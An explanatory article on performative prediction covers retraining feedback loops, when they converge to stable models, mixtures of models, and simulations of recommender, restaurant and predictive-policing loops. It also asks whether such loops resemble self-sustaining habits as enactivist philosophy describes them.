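# Performative prediction, retraining loops and self-sustaining behaviour

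## What happens when a model changes the data it is retrained on?

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it has to predict. An election poll can move votes, and a credit score can change the interest rate on which a borrower's repayment depends. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an action by being spoken, such as "I apologize" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed the mathematical framework for machine learning in 2020. Much of the theory since then concerns organisations' routine practice of training a model on recent data, using it, collecting the data that result, and training again. If the model has influenced those data, each new model learns partly from the effects of the last one.

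A retraining loop sometimes settles, after which retraining produces the same model every time. Enactivists, a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists, describe habits in terms that sound similar, as patterns of behaviour that keep themselves going. How far the similarity goes is an open question.

### A recommender and its log

A service that recommends short videos, for example, needs to predict how many seconds each viewer will watch each candidate video. Its model is a formula that calculates this number from facts about the viewer, the video and the moment, called features. The formula's adjustable quantities are called parameters, and theorists write the whole set as θ. Two models of the same design but with different parameters will give different predictions.

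Engineers choose the parameters using records of what people watched and a loss, which is a rule for scoring how wrong a prediction was. A common loss is the squared error. If the model predicts 30 seconds and the viewer watches for 20, the loss is 10² = 100, while a prediction of 21 seconds would give a loss of 1. Training is the search for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Statisticians call the average loss over a whole distribution of data the risk, so the formal name for training is risk minimisation.

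When the trained model is deployed on live traffic, the service uses the predicted watch times to help rank the candidates, shows the top ones and logs what happens. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which each record covers one showing of one video and lists the features, the video's length and the seconds watched. Short-video feeds play automatically, so clicks reveal little about interest, but a platform can log watch time for nearly every showing. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* described a ranking system that predicted expected watch time as early as 2016.

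Watch time still needs interpretation, because ten seconds of viewing means nearly finishing a 12-second video but leaving a 60-second one early. The logs that Liu and colleagues study record how long a video played but not why, so they can't be used to distinguish a deliberate replay from a video that looped by itself.

A recommendation model becomes outdated as new videos arrive and tastes change. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, consider frequent retraining on recent data generally a good idea. In practice, retraining often starts from the old model's parameters and updates them as logs accumulate, as *DIET* (2026) describes. Theoretical work mostly uses a simpler procedure called repeated risk minimisation, in which an operator deploys a model, collects the data that arise under it, fits the best model to those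 data, deploys that one, and repeats the process.

The recommender affects the log in two ways. It decides which videos people see, so a video with a low score is rarely shown and leaves few records. It can also change how long people watch. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a platform that displays videos with high predicted watch time more prominently, which influences their actual watch time. To get a log free of its own system's selection, a company has to interrupt the loop, for instance by showing videos at random. The short-video platform Kuaishou has done this, and *FlowTime* (2026) uses the resulting data to test predictions of viewers' interests.

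Standard machine learning leaves out both effects. It assumes a fixed source of data that no model can affect, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The newer theory replaces the fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying each model θ. Data also shift for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a school holiday or a new fashion, but the basic distribution map ignores these to isolate the effect of deployment.

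### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

Suppose viewers watch two equally good videos for an average of 20 seconds each when they see them in the same position (the numbers are invented). Because of an accident in its training data, the model predicts 30 seconds for the first and 20 for the second. The service gives the first video the better position, where viewers are more patient, and its average rises to 26 seconds. The next model, trained on these watch times, will predict six seconds more for the first video than for the second. The original error has shrunk from ten seconds to four, but only because the better position raised the video's watch time, so the prediction was partly self-fulfilling.

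Traffic forecasts can instead be self-negating, meaning that people's response to the forecast makes it wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation service predicts that a small cross-country road will be fastest, so many drivers take it and it jams. A model retrained on that evening's journeys might send the next crowd back to the main road, leaving the small road clear again.

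Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends on what people do with it. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Some school districts in the United States predict which students may fail to graduate so that staff can help them, and the help has succeeded when a student predicted to fail graduates. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine, where doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

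Long before recommender systems existed, economists and sociologists knew that a prediction can change what it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative published forecast would cause economic activity and so alter the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling kind of prediction in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes a sound bank that fails in 1932 because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The rumour caused the bank's failure, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton also explained that such errors last because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start. He used the term "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite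 case but left it aside.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suggests a useful test, asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the bank was going to fail anyway, the depositors were simply right. For the recommender, the test separates two explanations of a high watch time. People may stay with a video because it is good, whatever its score, or because its score put it in a good position. Real watch times presumably reflect both, and Hardt models them as a mixture of a part that does not depend on the deployed model (the stable signal, for instance the video's quality) and a part that comes from the prediction.

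Two formal replies to Morgenstern's pessimism appeared in 1954. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. All three asked whether a public forecast can change the outcome and still come true. If ŷ is the forecast and y = R(ŷ) is the outcome it causes, the forecast is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ). A correct forecast must exist if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a gradual change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

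The small road shows why. Suppose the trip always takes between 10 and 40 minutes. If the service forecasts 10 minutes, many drivers take the road and the trip takes longer. If it forecasts 40, they stay away and the trip takes less time. As the forecast rises gradually from 10 to 40, the actual time starts above it and ends below it, so the two must be equal at some point, perhaps at 22 minutes. A forecast of 22 minutes would then come true, even though drivers' reactions would make a much lower or higher forecast wrong.

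The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that forecasters would have to know R, including how far the public will believe them, and might never learn it. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives an efficient learning algorithm for a modern version of the problem. Retraining is a cruder method that also requires no advance knowledge of how people will respond. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes what happens, corrects the forecast and publishes again. A model is called performatively stable if it is optimal on the data that results from its use, so that retraining can return it unchanged.

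### Habits and retraining loops

Enactivism is a position in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set it out in *The Embodied Mind* in 1991, largely in opposition to the view of the mind as a computer that takes in sensory data, builds an internal picture of the world, plans, and sends commands to the body. Enactivists start instead from an organism acting in its surroundings. An animal's movements affect what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. Enactivists hold that perception and thought arise in this continual exchange.

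Many enactivists also draw on the example of the living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build its parts, including the membrane that holds it together, and those parts keep the reactions going. If the reactions stop, the cell falls apart. The cell can survive only within certain limits of temperature, acidity and other conditions, and these limits depend on its own workings.

Some enactivists claim that a habit can maintain itself somewhat as a living cell does, because performing the habit strengthens the mechanisms that produce it. For example, practice reinforces the coordination of finger and key that touch typing requires, long disuse weakens it, and a keyboard with a different layout disrupts it at once. The habit is therefore both a cause and an effect of its own performance, and it needs suitable conditions to last. The claim concerns only this circular dependence and does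 not imply that habits are alive in the way cells are. Other enactivists build their theories on the interaction between body and world and make little use of self-maintenance.

A retraining loop has the same general circular structure. The recommender acts by ranking videos and showing them. The ranking affects what people watch, and so what enters the log. The next model is trained on that log, which determines the parameters that produce the next ranking. Suppose the system ranks cooking clips highly, and their good positions bring them the watch time from which the next model learns to rank them highly. The ranking has then helped to sustain itself. It is less clear whether showing and logging count as acting and sensing as enactivists use those terms, but the similarity is close enough to be worth examining properly.

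On one view, a video ranking that survives retraining is a self-sustaining behaviour. It persists because it generates data that rebuild the parameters that produce it, but this happens only under certain conditions. If viewers stopped responding to prominence, or the company trained only on data from randomly shown videos, the pattern might fade.

On the second answer, the surviving model is the equilibrium of an optimisation that people run from outside. They chose the loss and they decide when to retrain. A training procedure computes the new parameters, and the ranking did nothing to create that procedure. The model comes back unchanged because it minimises the loss on the data it induces, which explains its survival without any further notion of self-maintenance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl also returns after a push, but it does nothing to maintain the bowl, whereas a candle flame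 helps maintain its own fuel supply because its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns.

A convergence proof cannot show whether a stable model settles into place like the marble or maintains itself like the flame, because both descriptions are compatible with the same equations. The answer depends on what counts as maintaining a pattern, and on whether the people and machinery that carry out the retraining are part of the loop.

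Research on performative prediction and enactivism developed separately. Performative prediction grew out of economic forecasting and the sociology of prophecy, and it uses tools from statistics and optimisation. Enactivism draws on theoretical biology and phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and its researchers have often used simulated robots to explore habits. No publication appears to apply the enactive criteria for a habit to a performatively stable model, so any comparison has to work from each field's own definitions.

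## When does retraining settle, and on what?

Whether a retraining loop settles depends largely on how strongly the model influences its own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives precise conditions under which retraining converges and describes the model it converges to. Work from 2026 extends the theory to environments where no single model can be stable.

### Stable and optimal models

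In the basic theory, the distribution map D(θ) has no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the environment therefore reacts to every model as if it were the first. Researchers have also studied environments with memory.

The performative risk, PR(θ), is the average loss of model θ on D(θ), the data that results from deploying it. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. It is hard to find because an organisation learns how people respond to a model only by deploying it.

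Retraining needs less information, because each round uses only the data from the current model, θₜ. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ. An organisation can check this by fitting a new model to the data it already has and seeing whether it beats the deployed one on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never give a reason to change the model. The organisation generally can't use the same data to establish that the model is optimal, since they don't include what would have happened under a different one.

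### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias responds to predictions about it. Before each toss the forecaster sees a marker X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, so it has a single parameter. The true chance is

½ + μX + βθX.

Here μ is the part of the bias that does not depend on the model's prediction, and β is the feedback strength, meaning how much the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose μ = 0.2, β = 0.2 and the loss is squared error.

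A forecaster who ignored the feedback would choose θ = μ = 0.2. But deploying that model raises the chance of heads after a +1 marker from 70% to 74%, so its prediction of 70% is too low. Retraining on the data produced under θₜ gives a new model, θₜ₊₁ = μ + βθₜ. If θ starts at 0, the successive models are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on. They approach μ/(1 − β) = 0.25, where the predicted and true chances are both 75%.

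The optimal model is different again. The average loss is PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2β)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2β), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | True chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its predictions overstate the coin's bias. The exaggerated predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss. Retraining would undo this gain, because retraining on the data from θ = 0.333 gives θ = 0.267, and further rounds bring θ back towards 0.25.

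Predicting an outcome of the coin can also make that outcome less likely, as happens with traffic. If β is −0.2, retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664. These values fall alternately above and below a stable point at about 0.167, getting closer each time.

### Why weak feedback makes retraining converge

In the coin example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by β, so with β = 0.2 the distance falls to a fifth. The convergence theorem extends this idea to models with many parameters and to more complicated responses. It uses three quantities:

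- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move per unit change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement with the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a heap of earth and finds the least work that would reshape one heap into the other. If a new ranking adds exactly two seconds to every watch time, the distance is 2.
- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.
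- The smoothness, L, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/L, retraining converges to a unique performatively stable point, whatever the starting model.

To see why, take two models that are a distance r apart. The data they induce differ by at most εr, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most Lεr. Because the average loss has curvature of at least γ, this change shifts its lowest point by at most Lεr/γ. Each retrained model is the lowest point of its average loss, so the two retrained models are at most ρr apart, where ρ = εL/γ.

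When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining reduces the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was. This makes retraining a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to exactly one fixed point, the stable model. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so every other model's distance from it shrinks by at least the same factor each round. If ρ is 0.2, five rounds reduce that distance at least a thousandfold. If ρ is 0.99, a thousandfold reduction may take as many as 688 rounds, which is more than 57 years of monthly retraining.

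This argument assumes the operator sees the whole distribution of data in each round, but real operators have only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues showed that with large enough samples the model will very probably get close to the stable point and stay there, under the stricter condition that ρ is below ½. However, the sample size their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities in each record.

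Later analyses of gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small downhill steps, gave better guarantees. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to use it. An operator can deploy the model after every update, which works well when feedback is weak, or make many updates before each deployment, which needs more data but can reduce the number of deployments.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions does:

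- **The loss is convex but not strongly convex.** Their example uses a loss that is a sloping straight line over the parameters from −1 to 1. A line has no lowest point in the middle, so the best model is always at one end. Deploying it reverses the slope, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback.
- **The loss is not smooth.** A loss with a sharp corner can also make retraining alternate between two values at any positive sensitivity.
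- **The sensitivity is too high.** When ε is equal to γ/L or greater, the models may fail to get any closer together.

Strong convexity is a surprising requirement, because in ordinary machine learning it mainly makes training faster. Here, the improvement from each round of training must also outweigh the shift in the data that deployment causes.

### Fixed points that do not attract

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, but it may carry a nearby model further away, in which case the stable model is a fixed point that doesn't attract. This is a weaker sense of "stable" than in everyday language and much of physics, where something stable returns to its position after a push.

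An example of high sensitivity from Perdomo and colleagues shows how this happens. It can be read as a forecast of tomorrow's change in a price, in cents. Suppose the price would rise by one cent without a forecast, but traders overreact, so that each cent in the forecast moves the price by two cents. If the forecast is θ, the actual change is 1 + 2θ. The only forecast that comes true exactly is −1, since 1 − 2 = −1.

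If the forecaster starts at −0.9 instead, the price changes by −0.8. Retraining makes −0.8 the next forecast, which produces a change of −0.6, and the following outcomes are −0.2, 0.6 and 2.2. If the forecaster starts slightly below −1, the forecasts move away from −1 in the other direction. A forecast of −1 therefore stays there only if nothing disturbs it.

In Hardt's model of watch time, too, a stable point can exist without retraining reaching it. With no added penalty on large predictions, a stable point exists for any β other than 1, but retraining reaches it from other starting points only if β is between −1 and 1.

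A stable point can exist in many environments where retraining would never find it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one always exists if the parameters lie within a bounded range, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite, however large. An environment can also have several stable points. Merton's bank plausibly has two, because a forecast that the bank is safe and a forecast that it will fail could each come true if people trusted them.

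When feedback is strong, finding a stable point may be difficult for any method. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. Most computer scientists doubt that an efficient general method exists for the hardest problems in the class, which include computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters.

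This describes the worst case. Some environments with strong feedback are easy, such as the price example, where a line of algebra gives the answer. An operator could add a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ and so lowers ρ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may eliminate the equilibria that made the problem worth solving.

Feedback can also pass through other organisations' models. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers several learners that share an environment and retrain at the same time. The paper uses a matrix to record how far each learner's deployment can move every other learner's best model. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius measures how much the whole network amplifies a disturbance in the long run.

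Suppose each unit of change in platform A's model moves platform B's best model by 4 units, but each unit of change in B's model moves A's best model by only 0.1. A disturbance that travels from A to B and back returns at 0.4 of its original size, so it dies out. An earlier condition, which combined the influences without regard to their route, would not guarantee this. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed noisy systems above the threshold in which any learner with only local information keeps accumulating losses for some period. This period is longer the closer the system is to the threshold.

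### How good is a stable model?

A stable model need not be the best one, but when feedback is weak it can't be far from it. Let K be the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable point and any optimal point is at most

2Kε/γ.

The bound shrinks to zero as the sensitivity approaches zero. If deployment doesn't affect the data, both definitions reduce to ordinary training and give the same model.

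Minimising the performative risk directly is often harder than retraining. Even when the conditions for convergence hold, the performative risk can be concave, so an operator who repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce it might end up at a boundary of the allowed parameters where the risk is not lowest. Retraining avoids this problem because it does not account for deployment's effect on the data.

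Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took real credit records for 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a classifier to predict default from ten features. Applicants could alter three of these: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each simulated applicant wants a low predicted risk but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the changes. The best response is to shift each alterable feature by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. These changes do not affect whether the applicant defaults.

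Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the researchers could plot the whole risk surface. There, the models settled close to the optimum with small ε and jumped back and forth with large ε.

A system can settle even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the main experiment γ was about 0.054 and L was at least 2, so the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. Repeated gradient descent has a stricter condition, which none of the tested values met, yet it still converged when ε was small.

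The experiment provides little evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers chose the form and strength of the response. Real applicants would differ in what they knew about the model and what they could change. Some changes, such as paying off debt, might also affect their chance of default.

### Mixtures of models

All the guarantees described so far require the data to change gradually as the model changes. But many organisations act on a cut-off, which can make the data change abruptly. Schools that predict graduation, for example, may help only the students below a cut-off, so a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

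Jumps like this can leave an environment without any stable model. In an example from the 2020 paper, the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No prediction matches the outcome it produces, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the operator use a mixture, which is a set of models, each with a probability. For each prediction, the operator draws one of the models at random using these probabilities, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on all the resulting data.

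In the example, suppose the operator chooses between θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.51 with equal probability. The lower prediction produces an outcome of 1 and the higher one an outcome of 0, so half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0. The best single model for these data is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture's average squared error is 0.2601, so switching to 0.5 would reduce the error on these data by only about 0.01. This gap shrinks toward zero as the two predictions move closer to 0.5.

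The mixture is different from its average, θ = 0.5. Deploying that average every time would make every outcome 0, and the operator would have a strong reason to retrain.

Farina and Perdomo proved that a large family of ordinary learning algorithms produces approximately stable mixtures. Their proof uses regret, a learner's total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If an operator draws at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the resulting mixture has a stability gap no larger than the average regret.

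The theorem needs no assumption about how the data respond to the model, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data to test it on. A population that reacts to a deployed model can't cause more regret than such an opponent could.

Gradient descent has no regret when the loss is convex. Retraining also has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, provided that each new model learns from all past data, not just the latest round. In the jumping example, retraining on the full history gives 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, …, and the models approach ½ because each new round is a smaller share of the data. Choosing at random between 0 and 1, the models that retraining on only the latest data produces, would not help, because both are always completely wrong. A constant prediction of ½ would do much better.

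This approach can require many deployments. For a general convex loss, the stability gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments, so halving the gap takes four times as many deployments. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo therefore looked for a method that needs fewer deployments in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

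Their algorithm deploys a model, uses the resulting data to measure the direction in which the loss would fall, and rules out a large part of the remaining parameter space. It repeats these steps, then calculates the mixture's probabilities without further deployments. To reach a gap of τ with d parameters, it needs roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments, so halving the gap adds a roughly constant number of deployments instead of quadrupling the total.

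They also proved that, when τ is no greater than 1/d, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The method is therefore close to the best possible for high accuracy, but it suits small models because the number of deployments it needs is proportional to d. That number would be impractical for a recommender with millions of parameters.

The same paper uses an imaginary game to give a short proof that approximately stable mixtures exist. An operator chooses a mixture, and a critic tries to name a single model that would have done better on the mixture's data. If the critic chose first, the operator could deploy the critic's model, leaving the critic with no advantage. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play makes no difference. The operator can therefore choose first and still keep the critic's advantage as close to zero as desired.

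In some environments, however, the gap can become arbitrarily small but never reach zero. If the loss is not convex, even approximate stability may be impossible, and Farina and Perdomo give an example in which every mixture has a gap of at least ¼. The guarantee does not directly cover deep neural networks, because their losses are generally not convex in their parameters.

Mixtures are unnecessary when feedback is weak. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a mixture from the faster algorithm gives a single model that is approximately stable. This includes the case ρ = 1, where the contraction argument fails.

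### Stability without self-maintenance

The results on mixtures show that, with a convex loss, an operator who is willing to randomise can reach approximate stability however people respond, even in an environment designed to prove every prediction wrong. This makes it doubtful that a stable model is evidence of some special organisation in the loop, as it might be if stability were rare.

One objection is that a mixture is a poor candidate for a self-sustaining pattern. In the jumping example, retraining on data from θ = 0.49 alone would give θ = 1, and retraining on data from θ = 0.51 alone would give θ = 0, so neither model reproduces itself. Only the mixture is stable, and the operator has to keep drawing models from it at random. On this view, single stable models could still be special even if mixtures are not.

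But a single model can be performatively stable without influencing its data, because the definition doesn't require any influence. For example, a well-fitted model of the return of Halley's comet is stable because retraining it on new observations of the same kind gives the same model back.

The coin is an intermediate case. At its stable point θ is 0.25, of which 0.2 comes from the bias the coin would have anyway and 0.05, or a fifth of the total, comes from the model's own prediction. Without feedback the coin would still have a stable point, at 0.2.

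Attraction is a stricter requirement than stability. It would exclude the price forecast of −1 but not the comet model, because an operator who deployed a slightly wrong version of the comet model would recover the right one at the next retraining. So a model can be both stable and attracting even if its effects do nothing to sustain it. Someone who claims that a retraining loop maintains a pattern the way a habit does has to show that the pattern's own effects help to keep it going.

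## What do feedback loops do in recommenders and other deployed systems?

Breaking a feedback loop and seeing what changes is a direct way to test whether a pattern depends on its own effects. Outsiders can rarely do this on a working platform, because companies keep their data private and most studies are too short (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers therefore simulate loops. Others run experiments with real people that cover only part of a loop, such as the effect of a ranking on clicks.

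### Restaurants that drop out of the data

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated about three years of weekly retraining for a service that recommends places to eat. They started from GPS records of real trips between October 2016 and March 2017, and drew 4,000 residents each from Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 from Chicago. The simulated residents keep repeating their recorded trips at the same times, and only the destinations of their food trips can change. For each food trip, the recommender offers the 20 venues it ranks highest among those that are close enough and not yet full that week, and the resident picks one, usually with a high score. Each retraining uses the last four months of trips, including those that the recommendations caused.

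To isolate the effect of retraining, Weng and colleagues ran the same simulation with a recommender trained only once, at the start. In the last six months of the retrained runs, between 21% and 71% of venues were empty, meaning they had no recent visits from simulated residents, depending on the city and the algorithm. The range was 5% to 30% in the trained-once runs. Retraining accounted for 55–75% of the empty venues in every case. (If 40% of venues are empty with retraining and 15% without it, retraining accounts for 25 of the 40 points, or about 63%.) In Boston, the number of empty venues levelled off within weeks in the trained-once runs but kept growing throughout the three years with retraining, so the retraining loop had not settled by the end.

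The losses build up because a venue that nobody has visited for four months is missing from the training data, so the recommender can't suggest it. The main runs assume that residents follow a recommendation on every food trip, so nobody can find a missing venue on their own and put it back in the data. Real diners sometimes do, so the simulation probably exaggerates the loss. An "empty" venue may still have customers, because the count leaves out tens of thousands of other people in the GPS records whose visits the simulation did not change.

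The theory of watch time described earlier does not cover this kind of disappearance, because Hardt assumes that a recommender can change how often each video appears in the data but never removes one completely.

Weng and colleagues also measured how much people of different incomes mix. They divided residents into four equal income groups according to the neighbourhoods where they live, and calculated what share of each person's company at venues came from each group. The segregation score is

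S = ⅔ × (the sum, over the four groups, of |share − ¼|).

It is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one. A person whose company is split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among the four groups would score about 0.27, close to the Boston average of 0.291.

The four algorithms in the main comparison use different information. UR-POI ranks the places a resident already visits by how often the resident goes there. ItemKNN recommends places that share visitors with those the resident has visited, and UserKNN recommends places visited by the ten people with the most similar histories. Markov uses the whole population's movements from one kind of place to the next. The accuracy figures below come from a conventional test on past visits. The score is higher when the place a person went to appears near the top of the list.

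| Algorithm (Boston) | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation after retraining | Venues left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Markov | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |

The most accurate algorithm produced the most segregation in all four cities, 15–21% more than in residents' real visits. UR-POI recommends a resident's usual places, the resident goes there, and the next version is trained on even more visits to those places. Retraining accounted for about three quarters of the extra segregation.

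But retraining reduced segregation under UserKNN and Markov. These algorithms send many people to the same popular venues, where incomes mix, and leave many other venues empty. The social effect of retraining therefore depends on the algorithm, even in one city with one set of residents. Retraining strengthened each algorithm's existing tendency, except under ItemKNN, where segregation barely changed.

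The simulation also shows how an operator could weaken a loop without giving up retraining. Weng and colleagues added a bonus to the score of any venue that few residents had visited in the last four months. In Boston this cut the number of empty venues by 54–75% and reduced accuracy on past visits by less than 15%. With two of the algorithms, they also tried a gentler remedy that matched each person's recommendations to the share of less popular places in that person's history. It made little difference, with effects ranging from an 8.7% reduction to a 0.9% increase, because people's histories contained so few of these places.

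### Do loops narrow people's choices?

Earlier simulations had fairly bleak results. According to Weng and colleagues' summary, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) used artificial users and found that feedback made people's behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them. Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, showed how reinforcement can narrow what each user sees. Mansoury and colleagues (2020) studied popularity bias, in which items with an early lead get more recommendations, which bring more clicks and then further recommendations.

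Later results have been more mixed. In several simulations, recommendations made each person's consumption more varied while the population converged on fewer items. A randomised field experiment on the music service Spotify found the reverse. One reason for the disagreement is that "diversity" can refer to one person's choices or to everyone's choices combined. If a thousand people with different small music collections each add the same hit song, every collection becomes more varied, but the collections taken together become more concentrated.

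Another reason is the choice of comparison. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and reported that the loop increased individual diversity. Largely the same team revised this conclusion four months later.

Barlacchi and colleagues' 2026 simulation used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The simulation retrained the recommender at regular intervals. By the end, users with higher adoption rates often had more varied consumption than those with lower rates. But at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell over time under every algorithm and in both datasets.

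Both findings can be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that heavy users of recommendations go from buying in 12 categories to 10, while light users go from 10 to 8. Comparing the groups only at the end makes recommendations look good for diversity, although both groups' choices have narrowed.

It is harder to tell how much of the narrowing comes from the recommender. When simulated users choose independently, 40% of their options are items popular with everyone, 40% are items they have often chosen before, and 20% are unfamiliar. The simulation updates these options from the same growing record of choices, so some of the narrowing could come from its assumptions about how people choose without recommendations.

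### Police patrols and the urn

Predictive policing can create a loop even if patrols don't affect crime. Software predicts where crime will happen, and the police go there and record the incidents they find. Incidents in places they did not visit are less likely to enter the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* classifies this as a model feedback loop, because earlier decisions determine which data exist. In an outcome feedback loop, such as the lender's, the decision changes the event itself.

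Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled the policing loop as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of a city's two districts, A and B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The balls stand for the crime record, and drawing one stands for a prediction based on it.

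Suppose a day's patrol has a 30% chance of finding an incident in A and a 20% chance in B. With equal numbers of balls, the department will add three A balls for every two B balls on average, which matches the real difference in crime. But as A's share of the urn grows, A also gets more patrols. Once A has 60% of the balls, its expected daily gain is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 balls and B's is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so A receives 69% of the new balls. This continues until almost every patrol goes to A, although B has two thirds as much crime as A.

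If the two districts instead have the same crime rate, any split of the balls tends to persist. A district with 70% of the balls gets 70% of the patrols and, on average, 70% of the new balls. The split the urn settles on therefore depends on chance in the early draws, and the department would see nothing in its records to suggest a mistake.

Ensign and colleagues proposed correcting this by counting fewer of the incidents found in heavily patrolled places. When the patrol finds an incident in A, the department adds a ball for A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn. For an incident in B, the probability is A's share. If A has 90% of the balls, the department counts on average 10% of the incidents it finds in A and 90% of those it finds in B. The expected gains are 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027 for A and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 for B, which is again three to two. The ratio is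 the same for any split, so A's share moves towards 60% wherever it starts.

This works because the department knows how likely it was to visit each district and can adjust for that. Without this correction, the pattern persists because the department treats a record of where it looked as a record of where crime happened. With equal crime rates, nothing about the districts favours one split over another, so an imbalance lasts only because of the patrols it produces.

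### A music chart turned upside down

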